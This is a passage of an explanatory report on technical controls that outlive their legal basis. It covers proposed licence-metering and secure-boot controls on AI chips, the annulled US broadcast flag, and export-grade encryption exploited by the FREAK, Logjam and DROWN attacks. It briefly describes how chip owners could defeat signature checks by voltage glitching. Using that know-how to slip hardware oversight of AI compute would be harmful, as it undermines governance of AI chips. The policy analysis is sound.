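# When the law behind a built-in technical control ends but the control remains

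## How a built-in control works and how its legal basis can end

A built-in control is a function in a device's hardware or firmware that reports on, limits or stops the device's use on someone else's behalf. Firmware is software stored in a device that runs before and beneath all its other software. Many built-in controls are purely commercial. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, where functions on the chip block the installation of unauthorised applications. Other controls exist because a statute, rule, treaty or order permits or requires someone to install or use them. That statute, rule, treaty or order is the control's legal authority. The authority lapses when it ends for any reason, and the devices usually last longer than the authority does.

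*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI chip could be made to run only with a valid licence. The licence is a small digital file that permits a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation done, perhaps in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another file. This is a proposal for AI chips, but Intel already sells processors with some functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock.

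Suppose a statute requires such licences and expires at midnight. The chip's meter keeps counting, and the chip will stop at the same point as it would have under the old law. Anyone who could issue a working licence before midnight can still issue one afterwards. The expiry changes only the legal position of the chip's designer, its owner and the office that issues licences. What they can still do with the chip depends on how it checks the commands it receives.

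### How a device checks a command

The check uses a pair of numbers called the signing key and the public key. The holder of the signing key keeps it secret and away from the device, and uses it to approve firmware or licences. The public key can be used to confirm an approval but not to produce one. During production, the manufacturer stores the public key in the device, in memory that nobody can rewrite later. To approve a file, the holder combines it mathematically with the signing key and attaches the result, called a signature. The device then tests the signature against the public key. The test fails if anyone has altered the file or signed it with a different key.

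The signature check identifies which key approved a file but doesn't test whether the keyholder had the legal right to approve it. A signature that a regulator makes the day after its statute expires therefore works as well as one made the day before.

A licensed chip must also prevent its owner from copying or reusing a genuine licence. O'Gara and colleagues would give each licence a number that rises with every issue, so that the chip can reject any number lower than the last one it used. Each licence would also name its intended chip by an identity number that the owner cannot change.

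In secure boot, a device applies the signature test to its own firmware at start-up, so it can run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). NVIDIA, the AI chip designer, has published little about how this works inside its H100 data-centre chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, therefore reconstructed the sequence by intercepting the traffic between the chip and its driver software. A small security processor on the chip starts first, and code fixed in the silicon checks that processor's firmware. The driver software on the host computer then sends the security processor another piece of firmware. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on that piece and lets it run, and that firmware then checks the larger program that manages the rest of the chip.

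NVIDIA usually bundles these two later pieces with its driver releases. An owner who installs a new driver may therefore also install new firmware that behaves differently.

Rollback protection prevents a device from returning to older firmware. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the device keeps a version number in secure memory and accepts only firmware with a higher one. The purpose is usually security, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old release with a known flaw. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* contains a restriction of this kind. Customers who use the company's Secure AI features with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for its Hopper systems, the family that includes the H100, have no supported way to return to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

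After a control's legal authority lapses, rollback protection still prevents an owner from returning to firmware that predates the control. It does not prevent the holder of the signing key from restoring a function that an earlier release removed, because the holder chooses the version numbers and can give the new release a higher one.

Attestation is a signed report of what a device is running. NVIDIA presents it as cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret into tiny fuses on each H100. At start-up, the chip combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a key, which it uses to sign its reports. According to Gu and colleagues, a report contains 64 records, each with a digital fingerprint of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The person checking the report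 compares the fingerprints with expected values from one NVIDIA service and uses another to check whether any of the certificates involved have been revoked.

After a lapse, an owner or an interested foreign government could use attestation to confirm that a chip runs a release without the old control. But the fingerprint only identifies the release, so somebody still has to inspect the code to learn what it does. Attestation also can't show what the key holder will sign later, because it covers only the firmware the chip runs now.

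The designer of an AI chip normally holds its signing key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's own account of the system, states that secure boot allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. The factory that makes the chip, the company that buys it and the government that regulates it do not normally hold the key. Petrie and Aarne conclude that anyone who wants to add a control to existing chips through firmware would probably need substantial help from chip designers. They add that this help need not always come from the main designer, because an accelerator board carries components from several manufacturers.

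A designer that installed a control because a statute required it still has the signing key after the statute ends, and so can still change the device's behaviour. This remaining ability is residual update power. An owner can sometimes defeat it by physical means. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that a device without protection against such attacks accepts unsigned firmware. The attack takes skill and access to each machine, whereas the key holder can prepare one file for all of them.

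### How legal authority ends

A law with a sunset, an end date written into the law itself, ends unless the legislature votes to extend it. One US example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which intelligence agencies can require US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Section 702 doesn't mandate a built-in control, but it is a clear recent example of how much can continue after a law lapses. Congress wrote the sunset into the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* as a repeal with a delayed date, and later amendments kept moving the date. On 11 June 2026 the House of Representatives failed to pass another extension. EPIC, a privacy group, noted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that the law was about to lapse for the first time since its passage. The repeal took effect the next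 day.

A legislature ordinarily repeals a law by passing a new act that ends it. The new act can also set terms, such as a period for winding down or what officials must do with their keys. The drafters of a sunset clause can set terms too, but they have to do so years ahead, before anyone knows how many devices will be in use or who will be running them.

Annulment by a court is the least orderly way for a control's legal basis to end. A judge may find that an agency had no power to make a rule, or that a statute breaches the constitution. Depending on the legal system and the case, the court may treat the measure as void from the start or delay the effect of its judgment to give the authorities time to respond. Manufacturers may already have built and sold devices that comply, and the law's drafters probably did not plan for it to end suddenly.

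A treaty can end when it expires, when the parties agree to end it, or sometimes when one party seriously breaches it. A single state can also withdraw, usually after a notice period, and if the treaty has many members, the others commonly remain bound to one another. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, termination frees the parties from further performance but by default preserves the rights and legal situations that earlier performance created. A national statute passed to carry out the treaty is a separate law and may well stay in force until the legislature acts.

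A law also doesn't always end all at once. A savings clause keeps parts of an ended law alive. The United States has a general savings clause in title 1, section 109 of the U.S. Code, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023). Under it, neither repeal nor expiry cancels a penalty or liability already incurred, unless the statute expressly provides otherwise. A company that ran its chips without a licence in the last month of the imagined statute could therefore be prosecuted after the statute expired. The clause doesn't create a duty to obtain licences in future.

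Under Section 702's savings clause, any order, authorisation or directive in force on the day of repeal continues until its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, three months before the repeal. Companies that received directives under it must still comply and keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Some commentators have suggested that companies might still resist. The court faced a similar argument in 2008, after a predecessor statute expired, and concluded that directives issued before the expiry remained in force.

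The date a law ends is a poor guide to when people stop acting under it. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection under FISA Section 702 can continue until 17 March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net, 2026) reported that calculation on 4 December 2026, almost six months after the law expired, when collection was continuing and Congress was still considering whether to restore the law.

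### What can end separately

A law behind a built-in control can have three effects. It can require a manufacturer to install the control. It can require owners to obey it, for instance by running chips only under licence and not tampering with the meter. It can also allow an official or a company to use it, by granting and refusing licences or by reading the reports that devices send.

These effects can begin at different times. CNAS notes that once lawmakers have mandated security features in the most powerful AI chips, the features "need not be used immediately". A dormant control is one that is present and able to work but not in authorised use. The effects can also end at different times. A legislature might stop requiring the licence check in new chips while owners of older chips still had to renew their licences. In the Section 702 case, the statute has expired, but companies must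 still obey existing directives and agencies may still collect under them. Once the certification expires, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target.

The effect of losing legal permission also depends on who holds the key. A public regulator generally needs a law that empowers it to act, so when that law ends, its use of the key becomes unlawful even though the key still works. A private company does not usually need a statute to operate a function in its own product, so the end of a mandate can remove its duty to run a control without forbidding it to continue. Contracts, consumer law and laws against computer misuse may still restrict it. The private company is probably the more important case for AI chips, because the designer normally holds the keys.

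A control is finished only when its legal basis has lapsed, its operators have given up the keys, and the hardware can no longer act. Years may separate these events, and the last two may never happen. Giving up a key means destroying every copy, which outsiders can hardly verify because a secret number can be copied without leaving a trace. Publishing the key would be worse, since anyone could then command the devices.

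Retiring a control means making it permanently unable to act. An update that deletes the licence check does not retire the control, because whoever holds the signing key can approve a later version that restores the check. Retirement requires a change that no signed update can reverse, such as blowing a fuse to cut the function off from the rest of the chip. Until then, the old operator, a new government or an intruder could bring a dormant control back into use, which is called reactivation.

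The order of events matters most for fail-closed devices, which stop when approvals stop. The licensed chip is one example. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors, 2025) proposes another, in which an added processor would block an AI chip that had not installed a firmware update within, say, three months. If the licensing office closes on the day the statute expires and destroys its key, every licensed chip uses up its remaining allowance and then stops or slows. Owners then cannot run their machines at full capacity, even though the law allows it. To avoid this, someone has to sign a final unlimited licence, or firmware without the check, before the key is destroyed. Until then, even owners have a reason to want the key kept usable.

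A fail-open device keeps working when approvals stop. The H100 appears to behave this way at start-up, since the sequence that Gu and colleagues describe doesn't require a new signature on firmware that is already signed. If NVIDIA never signed another release, existing chips should still start with the last one they had. They would receive no more security fixes, and any limit in that release would remain in effect. Attestation on the same chip can be fail-closed, however, because it depends on NVIDIA's continuing services. If the company switched those services off, a customer who required a current check for revoked certificates could not proceed.

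Four questions apply to any control that remains after its law ends. What ended, and did the duties to install and obey the control end along with the permission to use it? Who held the keys the day after the law ended? What could they still make the devices do? Did anyone use the control again, with or without a new law?

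## Television recorders that obeyed an annulled rule: the US broadcast flag

The broadcast flag is a short code that a US television station can send with a digital programme to mark it as one receivers should keep off the internet. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, ordered manufacturers to make new receivers obey the code. A court annulled the order in May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. Three years later some Windows computers would not record two NBC programmes, and Microsoft said that its software followed FCC rules. The computers had probably obeyed a separate copy-control signal that Microsoft had chosen to support, although some press reports concluded that they had obeyed the annulled rule.

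### What the FCC required

US stations broadcast digital television unencrypted, so anyone with a tuner could watch it. Studios and broadcasters told the FCC that viewers would put perfect copies online, and that the most valuable programmes would then move to pay television. The FCC accepted this argument in *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), although it acknowledged the threat was not yet imminent.

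The flag was already part of the technical standard for US digital television, which the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC) maintains. It is a series of bits. Some identify the code and give its length, and others are reserved for later use. The bits can't block anything by themselves, so a receiver that ignores them shows and records the programme as usual.

The FCC therefore had to regulate the receivers. Its rule covered any product, including a personal computer, that was made on or after 1 July 2005 and had a tuner for over-the-air digital television. When such a device detected the flag, it could send the digital programme only to outputs and recorders that used an approved protection technology. The trade magazine TWICE (2004) reported that the FCC had approved 13 of these technologies. Nguyen (2005) explains in *A Postmortem of the Digital Television Broadcast Flag* that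 a flagged recording could not pass to a device without the flag technology.

Viewers could still make recordings. The FCC renamed its proceeding from "Copy Protection" to "Content Protection" to make clear that the rule limited redistribution, not copying. Stations could choose whether to send the flag, according to the FCC's summary.

The FCC also considered encrypting the broadcasts but rejected this because viewers would have had to replace or add to their existing equipment, and because agreeing on a method might have taken years. Under the flag rule, older devices would keep working because they did not respond to the flag. Each was also a gap in the protection, so the FCC welcomed manufacturers' plans to add flag recognition before the deadline. Thomson and Zenith had written that they intended to do so, and Mitsubishi had written that it might do so in many products by the third quarter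 of 2004. The letters do not show whether the companies went on to sell such products.

### Why the court annulled the rule

The American Library Association and eight other organisations challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. To show that the rule would harm them, they described a university library in North Carolina that put short clips of a Univision programme on a password-protected site for a Spanish course. The court agreed that the flag would probably prevent this.

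No statute expressly allowed the FCC to control what a television set does with a programme after receiving it. The FCC relied instead on its ancillary jurisdiction, which lets it make some rules that Congress has not expressly authorised. The subject of such a rule must fall within the FCC's general remit, which is communication by wire or radio, and the rule must reasonably serve a duty that Congress has given the agency. The FCC argued that television sets fell within its remit because the Communications Act defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" used to receive it. It also argued that the flag rule served its duty to lead the change from analogue to digital broadcasting.

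The court rejected the first step of this argument on 6 May 2005. According to FindLaw's text of *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the judges reasoned that the Act covers apparatus only while it is engaged in communication, and the flag has no effect until the transmission is over. They added that the FCC had never claimed such a power in more than 70 years. Congress had also passed laws in 1962 and 1982 to let the FCC set certain standards for receivers, which suggested that the FCC had no general power to do so.

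The court struck down the rule only to the extent that it required devices to recognise and obey the flag. It did not rule on the libraries' other objections, that the rule conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC had reasoned poorly. Manufacturers could still build receivers that obeyed the flag, and stations could still send it. Of the three effects that a law behind a built-in control can have, the case concerned only the duty to install the control, which ended before it applied to anyone. Copyright owners then asked Congress for a statute to replace the rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that took part in the court case, says public opposition stopped the bill.

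### The NBC recordings of May 2008

On the evening of Monday 12 May 2008, users of Windows Vista Media Center found that it would not record *American Gladiators* or *Medium*, both on NBC. One of them, Justin Sanders, was trying to record from the Raleigh station WNCN. He published a picture of the on-screen message that restrictions set by the broadcaster prohibited recording of the programme.

A week later NBC admitted that it had flagged the programmes and called this "an inadvertent mistake", according to the Benton Institute's *NBC says it inadvertently flagged 'American Gladiators'*. This did not explain why Windows had obeyed the flag. A Microsoft spokeswoman told the news site CNET that the company had included technologies in Windows "based on rules set forth by" the FCC, and that Media Center "fully adheres to the flags used by broadcasters and content owners". TV Technology's *NBC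 inadvertently uses broadcast flag to limit recording* (2008) took her statement to mean that Microsoft had secretly built the broadcast flag into its recorder.

EFF noticed that Microsoft's explanation did not account for Vista's refusal to record the programme at all. Even if the FCC rule had been in force, it would have allowed viewers to record the programme and restricted only where the recording could go.

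On 28 May both companies gave a different account, according to the CNET report reposted in *Broadcast Flag by any other name* (Forno, 2008). NBC said that it had mistakenly sent a signal called CGMS-A (Copy Generation Management System for Analog), not the broadcast flag. Broadcasters and studios embed CGMS-A in a video stream to limit copying. Microsoft said that Media Center obeyed CGMS-A but did not support the broadcast flag on over-the-air digital channels or unencrypted digital cable. It also said that broadcasters and studios used CGMS-A in very limited circumstances, such as to protect video on demand.

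A CNET article of 22 May, which gkarris reposted in *Blocked TV recordings raise a red flag*, reported refusals to record among viewers with over-the-air digital television and viewers with basic cable. The over-the-air cases are harder to explain because CGMS-A is meant for analogue signals. Sanders used an HDHomeRun, a SiliconDust tuner that sends the digital broadcast to a computer without acting on any copy-control codes in it. Windows must therefore have blocked the recording because of something in the digital stream or a misreading of it. EFF asked viewers to capture the raw broadcast data if the problem came back, but CNET still had no technical explanation at the end of May.

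An update Microsoft released in June is further evidence that Media Center had refused to record over-the-air broadcasts. The update, KB950126, made Media Center record programmes from an aerial or analogue cable regardless of how the broadcaster had flagged them. Engadget's *Microsoft releases a patch for the "broadcast flag"* (2008) attributed the original problem to a CGMS-A setting of "copy never". The update is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement two weeks earlier that Media Center did not prevent the recording of over-the-air digital broadcasts.

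CGMS-A is therefore the best-supported explanation, since both companies named it and it fits a complete block on recording better than the broadcast flag does. Nobody published the captured data that would settle the question.

### Why the controls were still there

Microsoft had nevertheless prepared Windows for the FCC's rule. A post to the OpenDTV mailing list, *Microsoft and the broadcast flag*, quotes a Microsoft technical paper on how tuners should pass protected programmes to Windows Vista. According to the paper, a tuner built to this design "natively supports" the FCC's rules for flagged programmes and uses an output method that the FCC had approved. EFF found that the graphics company ATI had also announced support for the flag, in a list of changes to its driver software.

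The paper appears to conflict with Microsoft's later statement that Media Center did not support the flag. Both could be true if Windows applied the flag only with tuners built to the new design, which Sanders's was not. If so, Vista contained two copy controls. The control designed for the FCC's rule was unused, and there is no documented case of a station triggering it. Vista also applied CGMS-A, although no law required it, and NBC triggered that control by accident.

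The ruling gave Microsoft no reason to remove either control. Removing a function after designing and testing it costs money, and Vista needed similar functions anyway for CableCARD, a device that lets a computer receive digital cable channels. CableLabs, the cable industry's consortium, certifies CableCARD equipment and requires it to obey commands such as "copy never" and "copy once".

The broadcast flag and CGMS-A are plain markers that any station can add to its own programmes, so NBC could stop the recordings without a signing key. After the ruling there was no key to surrender or destroy, and every broadcaster could still send the signals. Whether a recording was blocked depended on how each receiver had been built to respond.

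Microsoft could still update the computers, and in this case it used an update to remove a restriction. Viewers could avoid the restriction themselves only by switching to other software, such as the open-source recorder MythTV, which was free to ignore the signals. The update left the restriction in place for CableCARD tuners and for set-top boxes connected by an analogue cable. Microsoft had a contractual reason to keep it for CableCARD, at least.

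The annulled rule stayed in the printed regulations for six years. On 22 August 2011 the FCC (2011) announced that it was deleting the broadcast flag rules along with other obsolete media regulations, and it adopted the order two days later. *Broadcast Applications and Proceedings* (2011), the FCC's notice of the change, described the deleted rules as having no current legal effect and made the deletion effective on 9 September. The FCC treated the deletion as an editorial correction and did not ask for public comment. The order did not change devices already in people's homes.

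The deletion may have been incomplete. A companion rule required cable companies that encrypted a flagged broadcast to pass on the information that it was flagged. The FCC's *Redistribution control of unencrypted digital terrestrial broadcast content* (2005) still contained this rule after the court's decision, which dealt only with receivers. The 2011 order removed the section that defined the rule's terms but did not list the rule itself for removal.

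### Encryption in the newer broadcast standard

US stations are now moving to a newer standard, ATSC 3.0, which the industry markets as NextGen TV. The FCC (2025) says its benefits include reception on mobile screens and emergency alerts aimed at particular communities. Many stations encrypt their ATSC 3.0 broadcasts, an approach the FCC rejected in 2003. An industry body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), runs the protection system and certifies equipment for it.

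A tuner could ignore the broadcast flag and still show the programme, but it cannot show an encrypted ATSC 3.0 programme without decrypting it. A3SA's role therefore gives it some say over which products viewers can use. According to TV Technology's *Securing the Future of Broadcast TV in the U.S.*, the consumer group Public Knowledge told the FCC that private companies would decide which manufacturers could offer access to free television. Anne Schelle, who heads the broadcasters' consortium Pearl TV, replied that much of the opposition misunderstands the security system or comes from groups that oppose ATSC 3.0 altogether.

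Some viewers could not watch free channels and complained. A3SA responded in April 2026 that the "vast majority" of the 18.5 million NextGen TV devices sold could decrypt the broadcasts, according to TV Technology's *A3SA* (2026).

SiliconDust's HDHomeRun, the tuner in the 2008 case, is among the products affected. According to a reply in *Encryption* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, the tuner must send the programme over the home network still encrypted, so the television or tablet receiving it has to decrypt it. A3SA had no solution for some of these devices, although they could already play protected video from Netflix. Lon.TV reported, during an argument over whether stations should turn encryption off for a test, that the National Association of Broadcasters blamed SiliconDust's design choices and that SiliconDust disputed this.

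In October 2025 the FCC's commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments on the move to ATSC 3.0, but the vote created no new rules. Lon.TV's *The FCC Vote on ATSC 3.0 Opens a New Comment Period*, from a blog that had lobbied the agency about encryption, reported that the FCC asked whether current encryption practices comply with the Communications Act and whether the FCC, rather than A3SA, should regulate the protection system. It also reported that the FCC asked whether formal rules should protect privacy and fair use, the right to copy for certain purposes without permission.

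In January 2026, Public Knowledge and other groups filed further objections to encryption in comments to the FCC (2026). In March, the station owner Gray Media argued for keeping encryption, according to TV Technology's *Gray Stresses Importance of DRM for NextGen TV in FCC Sports Probe* (2026). The same month, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) urged the FCC to complete the transition.

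In this dispute, Public Knowledge (2025) cited the 2005 ruling to oppose a petition from the National Association of Broadcasters, arguing that the FCC would exceed its authority by granting it. The ruling is probably a weaker obstacle to a rule against encryption, because such a rule would apply to stations that the FCC licenses and to the transmission itself, whereas the flag rule applied to receivers after the transmission had ended. Stations encrypt by industry agreement and not under an FCC mandate, so a court could not end the encryption by annulling a rule, as it did with the flag rule. The encryption would end only if the broadcasters stopped or if the FCC or Congress made them stop.

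## Weak encryption that outlasted US export rules

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of software with strong encryption, so companies built weak encryption into the products they sold abroad. These rules applied for years, unlike the broadcast flag rule, which a court annulled before manufacturers had to comply with it, and the weak options spread through the software that secures web traffic. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000. In 2015 and 2016 researchers showed that attackers could still use the weak options to break the encryption on connections to millions of servers.

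### What the export rules required

Encryption scrambles data with a secret number called a key. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has almost 17 million times as many.

Web software encrypts data with a symmetric key, which the browser and the server must both have. They agree on this key over an open network using a public-key method such as RSA. RSA keys have to be much longer than symmetric keys because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than guessing the key. A 512-bit RSA key is therefore weak despite its length. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999.

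The State Department controlled exports of most encryption as munitions until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over civilian products. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), mass-market software could pass a review in seven working days if its symmetric keys had no more than 40 bits and its RSA keys no more than 512. The software also had to prevent users from changing the encryption or the key length, and the company had to explain how the software did this. The bureau then supplied a sample text, which the company encrypted and sent back to prove that its product worked as described.

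Companies could sometimes export encryption stronger than these figures. Until the end of 1998, a company could export 56-bit encryption if it promised to develop products with key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority decrypt data without the user's knowledge. It had to renew that permission every six months and show progress. Exporters of other strong products generally needed a licence, which officials considered case by case. For a company selling software over the counter, it was easiest to stay within the 40-bit and 512-bit limits.

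### How the rules ended and the options stayed

Websites protect their traffic with a protocol called SSL, later renamed TLS. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. To accommodate the export rules, the protocol's designers added weak "export" methods, with 512-bit public keys or 40-bit symmetric keys. A server could then use strong encryption with an American browser and weak encryption with a browser sold abroad. As a result, servers in the United States also supported the weak methods, although the rules did not limit encryption there.

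The government relaxed the limits in steps. In December 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed exports of 56-bit products to all but seven countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000, allowed companies, after a technical review, to sell encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers outside those seven countries. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one. In June 2002 the bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the simpler mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits. The reduced rules stayed in force even though the Export Administration Act behind them had expired in 1994.

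The change in 2000 therefore removed the reason for the weak options but left some export controls in place. It also let a company lengthen the keys in a product that had already passed review just by sending a letter certifying that it had changed nothing else in the encryption. The bureau's summary of the changes listed no requirement to remove the short keys.

The next version of the standard, TLS 1.1, deprecated the export methods, and the main browsers stopped offering them. But the code remained in the libraries programmers use to add TLS to their products, and many servers still accepted the weak methods if a browser requested them.

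### FREAK

According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA, the French computing research institute, and his colleagues discovered the first of the three attacks. They were testing whether TLS software rejects handshake messages that arrive in the wrong order. They altered valid sequences by skipping a message, repeating one, or inserting one from another kind of handshake. Correct software should then close the connection. When a program continued the handshake instead, the team read its source code to find out why. Six of the eight libraries they tested had serious flaws.

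One flaw let several libraries, including OpenSSL and the one in Apple's devices, accept a 512-bit export key during a handshake that was supposed to use ordinary RSA. An attacker between the browser and the server could change the browser's request for strong RSA into a request for export RSA. The server would then sign and send a short key, and the browser would use it in place of the server's long one.

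The attacker then had to factor the short key. This took less than 12 hours and about $100 of rented computing, and later software let a non-expert do it in under four hours for $75. That is too long to keep a browser waiting, but many servers generated one export key when they started and reused it until they restarted, often days later. An attacker could factor the key once and then intercept connections until the server replaced it.

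A TLS handshake ends with a check that both sides saw the same messages, which should expose tampering. The check depends on a secret the two sides have just exchanged, so an attacker who has broken the short key knows the secret and can forge the check.

On 3 March 2015, the day of the announcement, 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export RSA, as did 26.3% of all HTTPS servers. The Linux news site LWN pointed out that the US National Security Agency's website was also affected. Censys later found that the shares had fallen to 6.5% of trusted servers and 11.8% of all servers. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. The steep fall among trusted servers probably came from a few large hosting companies that each changed many machines, because thousands of separate administrators would be unlikely to act so quickly.

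A connection was at risk only if the browser had the flaw as well. Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android and Mac all had it, while Firefox and Chrome on Windows did not.

### Logjam

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described an attack that needed no bug in the browser. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another way for a browser and a server to agree on a key. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number that the server chooses, and the export version limited the prime to 512 bits. The server signs the message containing the prime, but the signature does not cover the name of the method in use, and the export message has the same format as the ordinary one. An attacker could therefore ask the server for the export version and pass its signed answer to a browser that had asked for the strong version. The browser could tell the two apart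 only by the length of the prime, but most browsers accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits.

In a scan of the web in March 2015, the team found that 8.4% of the 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains accepted the export version of Diffie-Hellman. In the same group, 9.6% had accepted export RSA when FREAK was announced. Each connection also took less computation to break, because most of the work in attacking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and many servers shared the same one. Two primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable popular sites. The researchers spent about a week of computing on each prime, or roughly 89,000 core-hours, and could then break each connection in a median of 70 seconds. Some browsers time out sooner, but the team found ways to prevent this in others.

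Apache's developers built the most common of these primes into their web server software in 2005, five years after the government had stopped requiring short keys for exports. They later disabled the export methods in version 2.4.7.

### DROWN

The third attack, *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016), exploited SSLv2 without interfering with the browser's connection. SSLv2 was a 1990s version of the protocol with such serious flaws that most current browsers could not use it. Many servers still accepted it, and Juraj Somorovsky, one of the researchers, described it as "lying dormant" in a press release from Ruhr University Bochum (2016).

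In DROWN, the attacker records a normal modern TLS connection between a browser and a server. The attacker then sends altered copies of one recorded message to a server that has the same RSA key and accepts SSLv2. Each reply reveals a little about the original message if the attacker can work out the key protecting the reply, which is possible because the export method keeps only 40 bits of that key secret. Repeating this eventually gives the attacker the secret that protects the recorded connection.

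An attacker had to record about 1,000 connections to find one the method could decrypt, then make about 40,000 connections using the old protocol. The computing took less than eight hours and cost $440 on machines rented from Amazon. A faster version, which relied on bugs present in OpenSSL from 1998 to early 2015, took under a minute on a single processor.

In early 2016, 17% of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2, but 33% of all HTTPS servers, or 11.5 million, were vulnerable. The second figure was higher because some owners used the same RSA key on several machines. A web server that did not accept SSLv2 was still vulnerable if, for example, a mail server with the same key did.

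Aviram and colleagues also found that a client could make OpenSSL use the weak export methods even when the server's administrator had disabled them. The setting removed the methods from the list that the server sent to clients, but the code for them still ran if a client requested it.

All three attacks worked because servers used the same long-term key to authenticate both weak and strong connections. Companies had kept the weak methods to support a few old browsers, but sharing the key also put visitors with modern browsers at risk.

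### Who could use the weakness

Anyone with enough computing power could exploit the export methods without a secret key. Adrian and colleagues write that the key lengths were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, which had far more computing power than anyone else. That advantage shrank as computers became cheaper. The software written for DROWN tested 515 million keys a second on a graphics card that sold for $400. At that speed, one card can try every 40-bit key in about 36 minutes. Almost anyone with a technical education could therefore use a control meant for one agency, although no one had leaked it or decided to share it.

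There appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal or a government using FREAK, Logjam or DROWN, but the evidence is thin. *The SSL DROWN Attack* (2017), a blog written for a university course, reported that nobody had yet discovered an attack using DROWN. A victim would be unlikely to notice FREAK or Logjam, because the browser would show a normal secure connection. DROWN requires tens of thousands of connections to a server, which someone checking the server's logs could notice.

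Adrian and colleagues argued that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency breaking Diffie-Hellman on a large scale. Their argument concerned 1024-bit primes in virtual private networks, which companies use to link offices and remote staff. Those primes were a normal setting for strong encryption at the time, so the documents are not evidence that the NSA used the export methods.

### Lotus Notes and the government's key

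Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, found a different way to satisfy the export rules. Large organisations used its Notes software for email and shared documents, and customers abroad wanted the 64-bit encryption that American customers already had. In January 1996 the company announced an international edition with 64-bit keys and a concession to the US government.

Lotus' *Differential Workfactor Cryptography* describes the scheme. Whenever the international edition created a 64-bit key, it encrypted 24 of the bits with a public key that the government had supplied and attached the result to the encrypted data. Anyone with the matching private key could recover those 24 bits and would have to guess only the other 40, while everyone else had to guess all 64. At the speed of the graphics card used for DROWN, guessing 40 bits would take 36 minutes and guessing 64 would take about 1,100 years, although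 the exact times would vary with the cipher.

The NSA held the private key, according to a description of Notes that Cordian (1998) quoted on a mailing list for cryptography activists. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, called the deal "a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Critics noticed at once that every copy contained the same public key. Edwards (1996) quoted a newsletter that called the key a single point of failure, and wondered in *Lotus key breaking?* whether volunteers should try to break it. Anyone who broke or stole the private key would have gained the NSA's shortcut into messages from every customer of the international edition.

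IBM had no export reason to keep the scheme in new versions after January 2000, but it is unclear exactly when IBM dropped it. *NSA's Backdoor Key from Lotus-Notes* (Prekrolyjip, 2004), a post on a forum for Notes users, reproduces a text that describes the feature in the past tense but gives no version number or date. There also seems to be no public account of what happened to copies already installed. A copy that nobody upgraded presumably kept attaching the 24 bits to everything it encrypted, since the scheme did not depend on the export rules still being in force.

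An upgrade would have protected only new messages. The 24 bits travel with the data, so old messages in archives and intercepted copies still contain them. If the NSA kept the private key, it can read those messages as easily as before, and neither IBM nor its customers could make the agency destroy the key. The key gave the NSA lasting access to data that Notes had already produced, but unlike a chip designer's residual update power, it could not change how the software behaved.

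### A weak cipher in mobile phones

Unlike the export methods in TLS, which were openly labelled as weak, GEA-1 looked stronger than it was. This cipher uses 64-bit keys and protects GPRS, the data service of second-generation (2G) phone networks. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2022) attributes its design to an expert group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, in 1998.

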